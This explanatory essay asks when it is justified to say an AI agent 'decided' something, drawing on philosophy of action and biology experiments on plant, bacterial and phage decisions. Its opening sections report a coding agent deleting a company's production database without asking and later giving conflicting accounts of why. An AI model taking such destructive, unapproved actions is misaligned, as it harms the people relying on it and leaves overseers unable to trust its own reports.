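# What criteria justify saying an AI system made a decision

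## What it means to say that something made a decision

On a common working definition, a decision is the selection of one course of action from several, based on an evaluation of information. The word is generally uncontroversial when applied to people, such as judges or shoppers. Biologists also apply it to bacteria, plants and insects, and they have tests for when it fits. More recently, engineers, journalists and customers have begun to apply it to language model agents. A language model is the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and a language model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that its outputs cause actions such as changing a file or sending a message. People disagree about whether the word means the same thing in all these uses, and about whether that matters.

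Suppose a user asks an AI agent to free disk space on a company's server. The agent lists the largest directories, finds one that holds a customer's backup, and deletes it, although it could have asked the user first. The user tells the customer, "The agent decided to delete it." That may be a literal report of what happened. It may also be an as-if attribution, a useful shorthand that helps predict the system's behavior without requiring the speaker to believe that it literally decides. Or it may be a mistake, like saying that a river decided to flood a basement.

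The example is invented, but it closely resembles a real case. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. According to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote that the agent had hit a credential mismatch during routine work and "decided -- entirely on its own initiative" to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Railway's chief executive, whose company later restored the data, also wrote that the AI "decided" to make the call. The same word appears in the agent's output when Crane asked for an explanation, which *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire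 database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) quotes: "I decided to do it on my own." But in another passage, quoted by Leib, the output was that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only a test environment. Neither passage settles whether the agent decided or guessed. The model produced both afterwards, in reply to an angry customer, and a model that has learned from human writing would probably phrase a confession that way whatever had happened before.

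### Effects, selections, actions

If the backup had vanished because the disk failed, its loss would only be an effect of the failure. If a maintenance script deleted one directory at random whenever the disk was nearly full, it would be selecting one option from several, but nothing about the directories would affect which one it deleted. A decision requires that information about the options affect the result, and that some standard, or norm, rank one option above another. A system may represent its norm, as a written policy does, or have it built into its structure, as a fuse that melts above a certain current does.

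Deciding is also distinct from acting. A person can decide to resign and never do it, or change gear while driving without deciding anything. The disk agent might settle on deletion but be denied permission by the operating system, in which case it would have deleted nothing, though it had perhaps made a decision. Philosophers also recognise grades of activity. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, a fire is active when it burns a log, ants building a nest act in a sense in which the fire does not, and a person who knits a sweater acts intentionally, which a long tradition treats as an exercise of reason.

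In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, cited in the same entry, someone flips a switch, thereby turning on the light and alerting a burglar. On Davidson's view, this is one action under three descriptions, and it is intentional under only the first two. The disk agent's command can likewise be described as removing a large directory, freeing disk space or destroying a customer's backup. If the agent decided anything, it may have decided to do the first two and not the third. A claim that it made a decision therefore needs to specify what it decided to do.

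"Agent" is the loosest of these terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, but notes that in a very broad sense anything that causes something is an agent. Computer scientists have traditionally used the word for anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl, et al., 2024) points out that this definition includes thermostats. The paper finds that language model researchers now use the word more narrowly and treat agency as a matter of degree. They consider a system more agentic if it pursues complex goals without instructions on how to reach them, needs less supervision, or lets the language model determine what the program does next.

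Philosophers tend to use a different criterion. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) describes an agent as a system that things can be "up to". It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair, and nothing is up to an electric door. The paper concludes that the language models of the time were not yet agents in this sense. The phrase "language model agent" therefore names a type of software and doesn't establish that the software is an agent in the philosophical sense.

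### The strict sense and the loose sense

The best-known strict account of deciding comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who holds that to decide to do something is "to form—actively—an intention" to do it (quoted in Shepherd 2014, *Deciding as Intentional Action*). This happens in a moment. Weighing the options beforehand is deliberation, which may lead to a decision but is not part of it. An intention, unlike a desire, settles what to do. Someone can want clean teeth and believe that a dentist would provide them, yet stay at home until they intend to go. In this sense, the disk agent decided only if at some moment it went from not having settled whether to delete or ask to being in a state that settled the question and then guided what it did.

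Philosophers disagree about whether even people actively form an intention when they decide. Shepherd explains that before deciding, a person intends only to decide what to do, since an intention to decide on a particular option would make the decision superfluous. This leaves unclear what guides the choice when it is made. Galen Strawson thinks that most decisions are not acts, and that what feels like an act is a "distinctively rational reflex". Wayne Wu is open to the view that people control their deliberation while the decision itself is only its automatic end point. Shepherd defends the orthodox view, that deciding is an act, against both by treating deliberation as a skilled activity through which people control what they decide. A critic who says that a model's output merely happens, with nobody actively forming an intention, is applying a test that some philosophers think most human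 decisions fail.

Biologists and engineers usually ask for much less. Mele recounts how the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet wrote in 1985 that the brain "decides" to start a movement before the person is aware of it. Libet put the verb in quotation marks, but later researchers who modelled the same kind of experiment dropped them and wrote of a "neural decision" that occurs when fluctuating activity crosses a threshold. Biologists also have a literature on "cellular decision making". Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, argues that this literature creates a dilemma for anyone who thinks agency requires cognition, because they must then treat bacteria as either mere automata or full-blown thinkers. Anthropic's developer documentation titles one step in setting up a tool "Claude decides to use a tool", and describes the model assessing whether any of the tools would help and, if so, writing a correctly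 formatted request.

The working definition uses "decision" in the loose sense. Like the two-part definition that some biologists use, it requires a selection and an evaluation but not intention or awareness. That makes it easy to apply to software, but may also make it too easy to satisfy.

### How a language model agent produces an action

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The program running the model picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. The picking is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. If the model gives token *i* a raw score zᵢ, then at temperature T the token's probability is

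pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose that during the disk job only two continuations are possible, one that begins a delete command, with a score of 2, and one that begins a question to the user, with a score of 1. The delete command has a probability of about 73 per cent at temperature 1, 88 per cent at 0.5 and 62 per cent at 2. In theory, its probability approaches 100 per cent as the temperature approaches zero, but Kapoor and colleagues note that language models are not fully deterministic even at temperature zero. It remains disputed whether drawing from a distribution can count as choosing. A real command runs to many tokens, so a single draw rarely corresponds neatly to a single course of action.

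Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, then train it further for other ends, such as following instructions. The prediction objective doesn't completely describe what the trained model does, just as "it was selected for reproducing" doesn't completely describe a cat. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference from this objective to the claim that the model only predicts the next word.

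That further training now commonly teaches a model to write a reasoning trace, a passage of text that comes before its answer or action. The model computes each later token from text that includes the trace, so the trace can affect what follows. A trace such as "this backup looks old, I will remove it" is evidence about how an action came about, but it is sometimes poor evidence and may not be a transcript of the decision. Millière and Buckner point to some experiments in which the content and logical validity of the trace had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right, and models could even perform better after training on nonsensical traces.

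The model acts through a tool call, an output by which it starts an outside program. The developer supplies a list of tools with descriptions, and the model may respond with a structured block that names one of them and fills in its inputs. For tools on the developer's side, the model executes nothing. In Anthropic's description, the model outputs a request, the developer's program runs the command and returns the result as more input, and the model continues. In the disk job, then, the model wrote a short piece of text, as it would have done to ask the user a question, and an ordinary program on the company's server removed the directory. The surrounding program could have held the command until somebody approved it, and one of Crane's complaints about the PocketOS deletion was that nothing in the chain did so. Anyone who says "the agent decided" therefore has to specify whether they mean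 the model or the whole system.

### Testing behaviour and testing mechanism

One way to check the claim is to vary the agent's situation. An evaluator could rename the directory so that its contents are obvious, offer a folder of temporary files that would free as much space, or tell the agent that the customer has no other copy. If the agent deletes files less often when deletion would do more harm, and just as often when only irrelevant details change, that is some evidence that it evaluates its options. This is a behavioural criterion, which is based only on what a system does when its options, its information or the consequences of its actions vary. A mechanistic criterion is based on the internal process that produces the behaviour.

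For language models, the two basic tools of the second kind are probes and steering. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's internal activity, the large arrays of numbers it computes to produce each token. To build one for the disk job, a researcher would run the agent many times, record the activity shortly before the agent deletes or asks, train the classifier to tell the two kinds of run apart, and test it on new runs. If it does well, the activity contains information about what the agent will do next, but the model may not use that information. The probe may also be detecting something other than what was intended. Millière and Buckner describe probes that were meant to detect whether a statement was true but did worse than chance on the negations of the statements they were trained on.

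Steering means changing a model's internal activity while it runs to see whether its behaviour changes. Researchers used both probing and steering on Othello-GPT, a model that had learned only from transcripts of moves in the board game Othello. With probes, they could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to flip one square, the model's next move changed to fit the altered board. This is good evidence that the model used its record of the board, but not that it compared possible futures. Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that it played out sequences of moves in search of the best one.

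Which kind of test should carry more weight depends partly on an older disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts instrumentalists, who hold that it is right to ascribe mental states to a system whenever doing so predicts its behaviour, with realists, who hold that the system must have the right internal states. Behaviour alone does not seem to be enough for most people. Nahmias and colleagues asked participants to imagine robots that behave just like humans, including one that stands in a supermarket aisle with two boxes of cereal and finally puts one back. Participants credited the robots with less free will than humans who did the same things, on a scale that included the ability to make choices. In a second study, telling participants that the robots were conscious raised their ratings for free will but made no discernible difference to ratings for reasoning and reflection,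 which covered the ability to deliberate. These findings are about people's intuitions and prove nothing about robots, but they suggest that two people can understand "it decided" as different claims.

Simple cases can test a proposed criterion. A falling stone has no options, so a criterion that counts it as deciding is useless. A coin toss selects an option without evaluating any. A thermostat is a harder case, because it measures the temperature, compares it with a set point and switches the heating on or off, which may be enough to meet the working definition on a generous reading. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses intelligently by looking up each reply in a giant database of all possible exchanges. This lookup table could pass a behavioural test, yet it weighs nothing when it replies. Language models are not lookup tables, since they produce text that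 appears nowhere in their training data, but the case shows that a purely behavioural criterion can miss whether a system weighs anything at all.

The next cases are the bacterium and the fly. Biologists readily say that these organisms make decisions, though others doubt that biologists mean this literally. The bacterium is a useful check on the assumption that cleverer systems must be better candidates. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bacteria have a minimal kind of agency because they regulate their interactions with their surroundings and keep themselves alive, while artificial systems lack even that because they have no metabolism to maintain. People are at the far end of the range, and any sensible criterion has to count them as making decisions.

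Two separate questions about the disk agent remain. The first is whether the user is justified in saying that it decided to delete the backup. The second is whether anything practical depends on the answer, such as who owes the customer an explanation, how the company should supervise its agents, or what belongs in its threat model (a structured account of what could cause harm, by what route and under what conditions). Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think that a good deal depends on it, because people rely on machines but trust agents, and will leave a trusted agent unsupervised. But their own example of the cat also supports the opposite view. The owner of a cat that pushes things off tables stops leaving mugs there, and doesn't need a theory of feline agency to do so. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway began delaying deletions made through that route, which protects the next customer equally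 well whether the agent decided, guessed or malfunctioned.

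## How biologists test for choice in plants and bacteria

To ask whether a plant or a bacterium chooses, biologists need a definition of choice that doesn't assume a brain. In *Decision Making in Plants*, Lee, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2023) propose that an organism makes a decision when it selects between alternative courses of action by evaluating them using information it has collected, rather than at random.

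This is nearly the working definition, except that Lee and colleagues require an evaluation of the alternatives, not only of information. A thermostat evaluates information but never compares heating with not heating, so on a strict reading of this requirement it doesn't decide. But Lee and colleagues count the bacterium *E. coli* as a decision maker because it steers by whether a chemical is getting stronger or weaker, which means it compares two measurements, not two directions. A reading loose enough to include the bacterium also includes the thermostat. Lee and colleagues take a further idea from William Bechtel and Leonardo Bich that does separate the two. Organisms evaluate information against norms of viability, meaning standards for staying alive, whereas a thermostat's set point serves the householder. That difference is real, but it concerns whose norm it is, which the two-part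 definition doesn't mention.

The coin toss fails the second part. Block's lookup table is harder to exclude, because its replies aren't random and only the word "evaluation" rules it out. An experimenter can check from outside whether a system selects and whether the selection is random. Evaluation happens inside the system, so a behavioural experiment can support a claim of evaluation only by ruling out rival explanations one at a time.

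### Dodder, peas and creeping cinquefoil

Dodder is a parasitic vine that barely photosynthesises. Its seedling has no roots and only enough stored energy to grow a few centimetres, so it has to find a host within days. In *Volatile Chemical Cues Guide Host Location and Host Selection by Parasitic Plants*, Runyon, Mescher and De Moraes (2006) stood each seedling in a vial of water at the centre of a dry paper disc. They put a young tomato plant near the edge and traced the seedling's growth for four days. Of 30 seedlings, 24 grew into the half of the disc nearer the tomato. When the target was a pot of moist soil, an artificial plant or a vial of coloured water, only 12 to 14 of 30 did so, roughly what chance would give.

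Runyon and colleagues then tested the effect of smell separately from light. They used black pipes with a right-angled bend to connect the seedlings to two chambers, one with live tomato plants and one with artificial ones. Of 30 seedlings, 23 grew towards the live plants. When the researchers replaced the plants with pieces of rubber, one treated with tomato scent and one with solvent alone, 22 of 30 seedlings grew towards the scent.

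So far this is growth guided by smell, with only one real option. To test for choice, the researchers placed seedlings midway between a tomato plant and a wheat plant, on which dodder doesn't survive. The reported statistic (a chi-square of 12.57 for 23 seedlings) corresponds to 20 seedlings growing towards the tomato and 3 towards the wheat. Seedlings showed the same preference when exposed only to extracted scents. Wheat on its own also attracted seedlings, though the effect became statistically significant only after the researchers added four seedlings to the original 30, a practice that makes false positives more likely.

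The controls rule out random growth and moisture as explanations. They also rule out contact, because no seedling touched one plant before attaching to the other. They don't show that seedlings compare hosts. Wheat and tomato both give off a chemical that attracts dodder, but wheat also gives off one that seems to repel it, as 23 of 34 seedlings grew away from that chemical. A seedling that bends towards some chemicals and away from others will usually end up at the tomato without comparing the two plants. Runyon and colleagues suggest the repellent as a possible mechanism, and they put "selecting" in quotation marks. Lee and colleagues write, without quotation marks, that dodder rejects wheat. They add that it grows more slowly and with fewer tendrils when wheat is the only host, but Runyon and colleagues report no such measurements.

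The pea experiment is harder to dismiss as evidence of choice. If a grower cuts off the tip of a pea seedling's main root, the plant can grow two equal roots, and the grower can put each in its own pot. The same plant then grows in two soils at once, so differences between plants can't explain a preference for one soil. Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh (2016), in *Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity*, gave one pot a constant nutrient supply and the other a fluctuating supply with the same average. They based their prediction on a theory about foraging animals. Oxford University's *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to ‘gamble’* (2016) illustrates the theory with a stranded traveller who needs $900 to get home. The traveller should prefer a coin toss for $1,000 to a certain $800, although the toss pays less on average. A plant in very poor soil is in a similar position because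 the average nutrient supply won't keep it alive, but a period of higher supply might.

As the theory predicts, the peas grew more roots in the fluctuating pot when the average nutrient level was below 0.01 grams per litre, and more in the constant pot when it was 0.15 grams or more. In a preliminary test they had grown more roots in the richer of two pots, but that tendency can't explain this result because neither pot was richer here. A fixed preference for constant or fluctuating soil can't explain it either, because the pot they favoured changed with the nutrient level.

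Dener and colleagues nevertheless point to a simpler explanation, in which growth responds non-linearly to nitrogen. Suppose, as a made-up example, that root growth in a pot follows an S-shaped curve, g(n) = n²/(1 + n²), where n is the nutrient level in arbitrary units. A steady supply of 0.3 gives growth of 0.08, while a supply that alternates between 0 and 0.6 gives 0 and 0.26, or 0.13 on average, so roots grow more in the fluctuating pot. At a steady supply of 2, growth is 0.8, while a supply that alternates between 1 and 3 gives an average of 0.7, so roots grow more in the constant pot. The roots in this example have no sensitivity to risk. They grow according to the nutrients they have at the moment, and the shape of the curve determines which pot has more growth. Alex Kacelnik, who co-wrote the paper, said in Oxford University's statement that nobody yet knew how plants sense variance,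 or whether their physiology is specifically adapted to risk. He still proposed to model their decisions as one would model an intelligent agent's, which is a clear case of as-if attribution.

Creeping cinquefoil (*Potentilla reptans*) is a low herb that spreads by runners. When neighbours shade it, it can grow upwards, make leaves with more area for their weight, or send runners sideways. In *Decision-making in plants under competition*, Gruntman, Groß and colleagues (2017) predicted which response would suit which neighbours, then simulated the neighbours with plastic filters. They propagated cuttings from 20 sites around Tübingen and put one offshoot of each into each of four settings, 80 plants in all. Vertical strips of green filter, either 15 or 50 centimetres tall, surrounded each plant and changed the light much as leaves do. To imitate sparse neighbours, the researchers alternated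 green strips with clear ones.

After nine weeks, the plants among short, dense strips had grown most steeply, and those among tall, dense strips had the most leaf area per gram, as predicted. The evidence was weaker for the third prediction, that plants would escape sideways from tall but sparse neighbours. Runners were somewhat longer under tall strips, but Gruntman and colleagues found no difference in total runner length between sparse and dense settings, which would be needed to show that the plants were escaping.

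Because every genetic line grew in all four settings, inherited differences can't account for the pattern. Chemical signals from neighbours can't account for it either, because the plastic strips had no roots and gave off no leaf scents. And since the steepest growth and the broadest leaves appeared in different settings, the plants weren't simply showing more of one response as the shade deepened. But each setting also had its own pattern of light. For instance, the ratio of red to far-red light rose with height only among short, dense strips. Gruntman and colleagues treat such patterns as the information that the plants use. A sceptic could argue that each pattern just triggers one form of growth, in which case a lookup table with four entries would produce the same data. Distinguishing between these explanations would take an experiment that held the light constant and varied something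 else that ought to matter, such as the plant's reserves.

### Whether plants only react

The philosopher Fred Adams turns this suspicion into a general objection. In the summary by Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, in *Are plants cognitive?*, he holds that plants and bacteria respond "to the here-and-now in a hardwired, inflexible manner". His comparison is a garage door whose sensor stops it from closing on an obstacle. The door's behaviour depends on information, and so does that of a plant that folds its leaves in the cold, but on his view neither thinks, and biologists who write that plants decide are speaking figuratively. (Carrie Figdor, another philosopher, takes such verbs literally.)

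The objection has two parts, and the weaker is that plants respond only to the here and now. *The Effects of Nutrient Dynamics on Root Patch Choice* describes an earlier split-root experiment with 360 pea plants, in which some roots received a steady supply of nutrients and others a supply that rose or fell over time. According to Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, work of this kind indicates that peas put more growth into a root whose supply is rising than into one whose supply is higher but steady. A plant couldn't do this by responding only to the present level. They also describe a mallow, *Lavatera cretica*, whose leaves turn at night towards where the sun will rise and keep doing so for some days without sun. Adams doubts that this is the right sort of anticipation unless the plant represents the future. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo answer that he has confused what the plant does with how it does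 it. They are right that these are separate questions, although an internal clock would be enough to turn the leaves.

Segundo-Ortin and Calvo answer the charge that plant behavior is hardwired by pointing to plants that combine cues. In one experiment, thale cress roots growing down through ordinary gel curved back up before they touched a salty layer beneath. In another, velvetleaf roots spread widely when the plant grew alone, wherever the nutrients lay, but their spread depended on the nutrient layout when a competitor was present. No rule based on a single cue fits these results. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo concede, however, that one cue might simply override another. "Grow down unless it is salty" amounts to two hardwired responses linked together. The velvetleaf result is harder to explain this way, but the experiment had only six combinations of nutrient layout and competition, so a table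 listing a fixed response to each would cover them.

Being hardwired may matter less than Adams thinks. A traditional chess program scores positions by a rule that never changes, but it still compares moves. A plant could likewise inherit a fixed way of weighing options. The two-part definition requires evaluation, and a fixed rule can meet that requirement if it compares options instead of just triggering a response.

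### When chance is useful

The words "not random" create a different problem. Lambda is a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Inside an *E. coli* cell, it either copies itself and bursts the cell (lysis) or inserts its DNA into the cell's and lies dormant (lysogeny). Biologists have for decades called this a decision, yet the outcome varies between genetically identical cells under identical conditions. In the data that *Counting to two* (Harju, Guessous and colleagues, 2026) uses to check its model, roughly 20 to 40 per cent of cells infected by a single phage end up carrying a dormant virus.

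Some of this variation has causes that early experiments couldn't detect. In *Decision Making at a Subcellular Level Determines the Outcome of Bacteriophage Infection*, Zeng, Skinner and colleagues (2010) made glowing phages so they could count how many landed on each cell, then filmed what happened. Dormancy was more common when more phages infected a cell and when the cell was short. *Stochastic Cellular Fate Decision Making by Multiple Infecting Lambda Phage* gives a plausible reason for the effect of phage number, which is that dormancy protects the virus from extinction when phages are overabundant or the cell is malnourished.

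The model that fitted best was one in which each phage goes one way or the other separately and the cell carries a dormant virus only if all of them "vote" for it. If m phages infect a cell whose length is l times the median, the probability of dormancy is

P = [f(m/l)]ᵐ, where f(x) = xʰ/(Kʰ + xʰ),

and Zeng and colleagues estimated h at about 2.07 and K at about 1.17. In a cell of median length, a lone phage therefore goes dormant about 42 per cent of the time. With two phages, the chance for each rises to about 75 per cent and the chance that both do so is about 57 per cent.

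Ido Golding, who led that work, later warned against reading too much into the remaining chance. In *Infection by bacteriophage lambda* (Golding, 2018), he points out that the randomness of lambda's decision began as a hypothesis from computer simulations, and that a fully deterministic model fitted the data of the time equally well. Apparent noise may be a difference that nobody has measured yet. He accepts, though, that each phage's step is still partly probabilistic. Harju and colleagues call the outcome both informed and stochastic. In their model, it depends on which of two viral proteins reaches a threshold first, within about five minutes of infection. An enzyme in the cell destroys the protein for dormancy, which usually reaches the threshold too late unless several phages are producing it, but random fluctuations can change the result in either direction.

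That combination seems sensible, and it suggests a way to read "not random" in the definition. The information should change the odds of an outcome, but it needn't fix the outcome. Lambda then meets the definition, though the coin still doesn't. On this reading, drawing tokens from a probability distribution doesn't by itself disqualify a language model.

*Beyond Resistance* distinguishes bet-hedging, in which cells diversify by chance alone before a stress comes, from plasticity, in which a cell detects a signal and adjusts to it. As an example of bet-hedging, about one cell in a million in a fast-growing *E. coli* population has stopped growing, according to *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals*. If an antibiotic arrives, these "persisters" may survive and regrow the population. *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype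 switching in bacteria* explains that such random switching is a viable alternative to plasticity where useful information is missing or conditions change too fast to follow.

*Bet Hedging in Yeast by Heterogeneous, Age-Correlated Expression of a Stress Protectant* strictly defines hedging as lowering a population's arithmetic mean fitness across environments while raising its geometric mean. Suppose a population without hedging quadruples in a good season and falls to a hundredth of its size in a bad one, while a hedging population triples in a good season and halves in a bad one. If the two kinds of season are equally common, the population without hedging has the higher arithmetic mean, about 2.0 against 1.75. But growth compounds, so after one good season and one bad one, that population is at 4 per cent of its original size and the hedging one is at 150 per cent.

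A cell that stops growing in this way helps its lineage, but it hasn't decided anything, because it has no information about whether an antibiotic is coming. Natural selection has shaped how often cells switch, but no cell uses that history when it switches. By contrast, a person who tosses a coin to pick a restaurant has decided to toss it. Bet-hedging shows that a selection can be adaptive and still fail the definition. This conclusion holds only if the switching is independent of cues, and Golding's warning applies here too.

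### Decisions, reflexes and homeostasis

A definition of "decision" that includes viruses can be criticized for including everything. Severs and Wang (2025), in *Continual decision‐making dynamics across biological organisms*, call this the granularity problem: researchers put one label on processes that work in very different ways. A definition that is too liberal covers nearly any adaptive response, including reflexes and homeostasis (keeping an internal condition steady, as sweating does for body temperature), so that "decision" no longer explains anything, while a definition that is too strict leads researchers to look only for the human case. Severs and Wang also describe a problem about levels, which lambda illustrates. On Zeng and colleagues' account, both the individual phage and the infected cell could be said to have made the decision.

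To solve this, they add three constraints. Past interactions must leave traces that accumulate and can't be wiped from the system's history, the system must select actions flexibly, and the changes must last long enough to affect later behaviour. Their main example is slime mould, a single giant cell that crawls in search of food. It leaves a trail of slime and tends to avoid places where it has already been, whereas a knee-jerk reflex leaves no such record.

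Testing for the influence of history is useful, but it classifies some cases oddly. A thermostat that learns a household's routine would arguably satisfy all three constraints. The dodder and cinquefoil experiments provide no evidence of a decision by this standard, because neither varied the plant's past, yet Severs and Wang list cinquefoil among the organisms with decision-like behaviour. They also propose offering slime mould a choice between an old, deteriorating food trail and a richer new source. If it stuck to the old trail, that would support their framework but count against the idea that the organism was evaluating its alternatives. They acknowledge that the framework doesn't yet capture how an organism ranks its options by internal goals or preferences. The second part of the two-part definition concerns that ranking.

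### Four things to vary

An evaluator can apply the methods in these experiments to any system that can do more than one thing, because none of the methods depends on leaves or cells.

The options are the easiest thing for experimenters to change. Dodder grows towards wheat when only wheat is present, but towards tomato when both are. A system that takes the poorer option only when no better one is available is doing more than responding to a stimulus, but the example of the repellent chemical shows that it may not be doing much more. Experimenters also need to include dummy options, such as the artificial plant, and to swap the options' positions in case the system favours one side.

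An evaluator can also change the information about the options without changing the options themselves. The scented rubber did this by giving seedlings the smell of a tomato plant when no plant was there. If behaviour follows the false signal, the selection depends on information rather than on some other effect of the real thing.

The plant experiments handled internal state less well than any other variable. The peas in poor soil were presumably also short of nutrients, so the soil and the plant's condition changed together. A cleaner test would offer identical options to a well-fed organism and a starved one, and Severs and Wang suggest something like this for slime mould. Adams's garage door would behave the same way every time under identical conditions.

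Varying the stakes comes closest to testing whether an organism evaluates its options. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which slime mould made trade-offs when reaching food meant exposure to danger. An experimenter can raise the danger step by step and measure how much richer the food has to be before the organism goes for it. A reflex to danger would produce the same response however rich the food was. If the richness required rises smoothly with the danger, that suggests something in the system compares the two on one scale. The evidence is stronger if the experimenter uses combinations that neither evolution nor a designer is likely to have prepared the system for. No table small enough to fit inside a seedling would pass that test, although Block's table would, because it has an entry for everything.

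## The mechanisms behind decisions in bacteria, flies and bee swarms

Only evidence about internal workings could distinguish Block's lookup table from a system that weighs its options. In *Grounding cognition*, Bechtel and Bich (2021) describe what to look for in terms general enough to apply to a single cell.

Bechtel and Bich divide an organism's parts by the job they do. Production mechanisms break down sugar, build proteins or move the cell. Without control, they would run whenever they had energy and raw material, but a cell has neither the energy nor the room to make all its proteins at once. Control mechanisms measure conditions inside and outside the organism and switch or adjust the production mechanisms accordingly. On Bechtel and Bich's account, a system makes a decision when it could operate in more than one way, takes measurements from several sources, evaluates the options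 by a norm, and selects one.

In a cell, the norm can be built into the control mechanism, as it is in a fuse. For instance, a repressor protein binds to some genes and stops the cell from reading them. When the right molecule binds to the repressor, the repressor changes shape and releases the DNA. The repressor's shape determines which molecule counts as a reason to read the gene.

With this account, a researcher can go beyond the two-part definition and look for a part that measures and can adjust another part connected to it. The best-studied example is how *E. coli* finds food.

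### How *E. coli* steers

*E. coli* swims with a handful of flagella, long filaments that each have a rotary motor at the base. According to *A Multi-Scale Approach to Modeling E. coli Chemotaxis*, the motors turn about 100 times a second and can turn either way. When all of them turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in what is called a run. If any motor turns clockwise, its filament leaves the bundle and the cell tumbles, which points it in a random direction. Because the cell can't aim, it can only change how long it runs before it next tumbles.

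In Bechtel and Bich's terms, the flagellum is the production mechanism. The control mechanism is a chain of proteins, which *Escherichia coli Remodels the Chemotaxis Pathway for Swarming* describes. A protein called CheW connects receptors in the cell's membrane to an enzyme called CheA. At a steady background rate, CheA attaches a phosphate group to itself and transfers it to another protein, CheY. CheY carrying the phosphate binds to a motor and makes it more likely to turn clockwise. Another protein, CheZ, removes the phosphate from CheY, so the signal to tumble fades unless CheA keeps renewing it.

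When an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate binds to a receptor, CheA becomes less active. Less CheY then carries phosphate, the motors keep turning counterclockwise and the run goes on for longer. A repellent has the opposite effect. (Bechtel and Bich's own summary of the chemistry has binding switch this chain on, which fits repellents but would make a cell tumble more as food increased. Their argument survives the correction.)

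The chain described so far responds to the amount of attractant, which wouldn't help a cell find more. The cell has to detect whether the amount is rising, and it is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends while it swims. *Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil* explains that the cell compares concentrations over time instead. This requires a memory, which consists of methyl groups, small chemical tags on the receptors.

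An enzyme called CheR adds these tags. Another, CheB, removes them, but it works well only when CheA has given it a phosphate. Tagged receptors are better at keeping CheA active. When the cell swims into richer water, the attractant makes CheA less active, CheB slows down, and tags accumulate until CheA is back at its background rate. The number of tags is therefore a slightly out-of-date record of the concentration. If the attractant keeps rising, the record lags behind binding and the run continues. If the level stops rising, the record catches up and the cell goes back to tumbling at its usual rate. The system can respond to a change of about one part in a thousand in the share of receptors that are occupied, according to *An Agent-Based Model of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis*.

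The mechanism helps explain how a bacterium can select between options even though it compares two moments and never two directions. The cell can carry on or tumble, and one signal ranks both options, since whatever favours carrying on counts against tumbling. The norm lies in a single connection, through which attractant inhibits CheA. If a mutation reversed that connection, the cell would take the same measurements but swim away from its food.

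Unlike Fred Adams's garage door, the chain also does more than pass on one stimulus. *E. coli* has five types of receptor, including one that responds to the cell's own energy supply. The number of receptors of each type differs between cells and changes when other bacteria are nearby, so two cells in the same drop of water may respond differently.

### Whether an enzyme decides

Bechtel and Bich's first example of a decision-maker is much smaller than a bacterium. It is a single molecule, an allosteric enzyme, which has two binding sites. When a molecule binds to the first site, the enzyme changes shape, which alters how fast the second site drives a chemical reaction. Bechtel and Bich write that the enzyme "makes a decision" about the rate of the reaction, in accordance with a norm built into its structure. They argue that this norm is more than a theorist's interpretation, because the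 organism builds the enzyme and the enzyme helps keep the organism alive.

This account seems too broad. Human cells contain allosteric enzymes too, so a person in a dreamless sleep would be making decisions in every organ. Bechtel and Bich would probably accept that, since they complain that cognitive scientists study only high-level, explicit decisions and ignore the many others that go on inside their participants. But if a decision occurs wherever a molecule changes shape, we learn almost nothing about a system from hearing that it made one. Severs and Wang's worry about overly liberal definitions applies here.

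The comparison with a thermostat is also awkward, since a thermostat arguably does more evaluating than the enzyme. This account excludes the thermostat because it doesn't belong to a system that builds and maintains itself. Suppose a chemist copied one of a cell's allosteric enzymes exactly and injected the copy into the cell. The copy would respond to the same molecules in the same way as the original, but the cell wouldn't have built the norm into it. Someone who says that the original decides and the copy doesn't is relying on where the enzymes came from, and no examination of how they work could support that claim.

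A fairly easy repair is to use the fuller definition that Bechtel and Bich give later in their paper, which requires a system to integrate information from multiple sources and evaluate alternative modes of operation. They call an enzyme with one sensory site a "minimal example", but it seems to fall just short of this definition, because it has nothing to integrate and only speeds up or slows down a single reaction. *E. coli* passes, since several kinds of receptor feed into one choice between running and tumbling. The fuller definition does not exclude a sophisticated thermostat, such as one that takes account of the weather forecast and the price of electricity. Anyone who wants to exclude that thermostat has to defend the requirement of self-maintenance on its own merits.

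Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno hold that cognition needs a nervous system, because only neurons let an organism have norms independent of those of its metabolism. One reason for thinking so is that neurons let an animal act on an internal model of something it can't currently sense. Bechtel and Bich reply with the example of *Synechococcus elongatus*, a bacterium that keeps time. Its protein KaiC has two sites that gain and lose phosphates in a fixed order over about 24 hours. Neither site has a phosphate in the early morning, one does by late afternoon, both do in the early evening, and only the other does late at night. The state of KaiC influences which genes the cell expresses.

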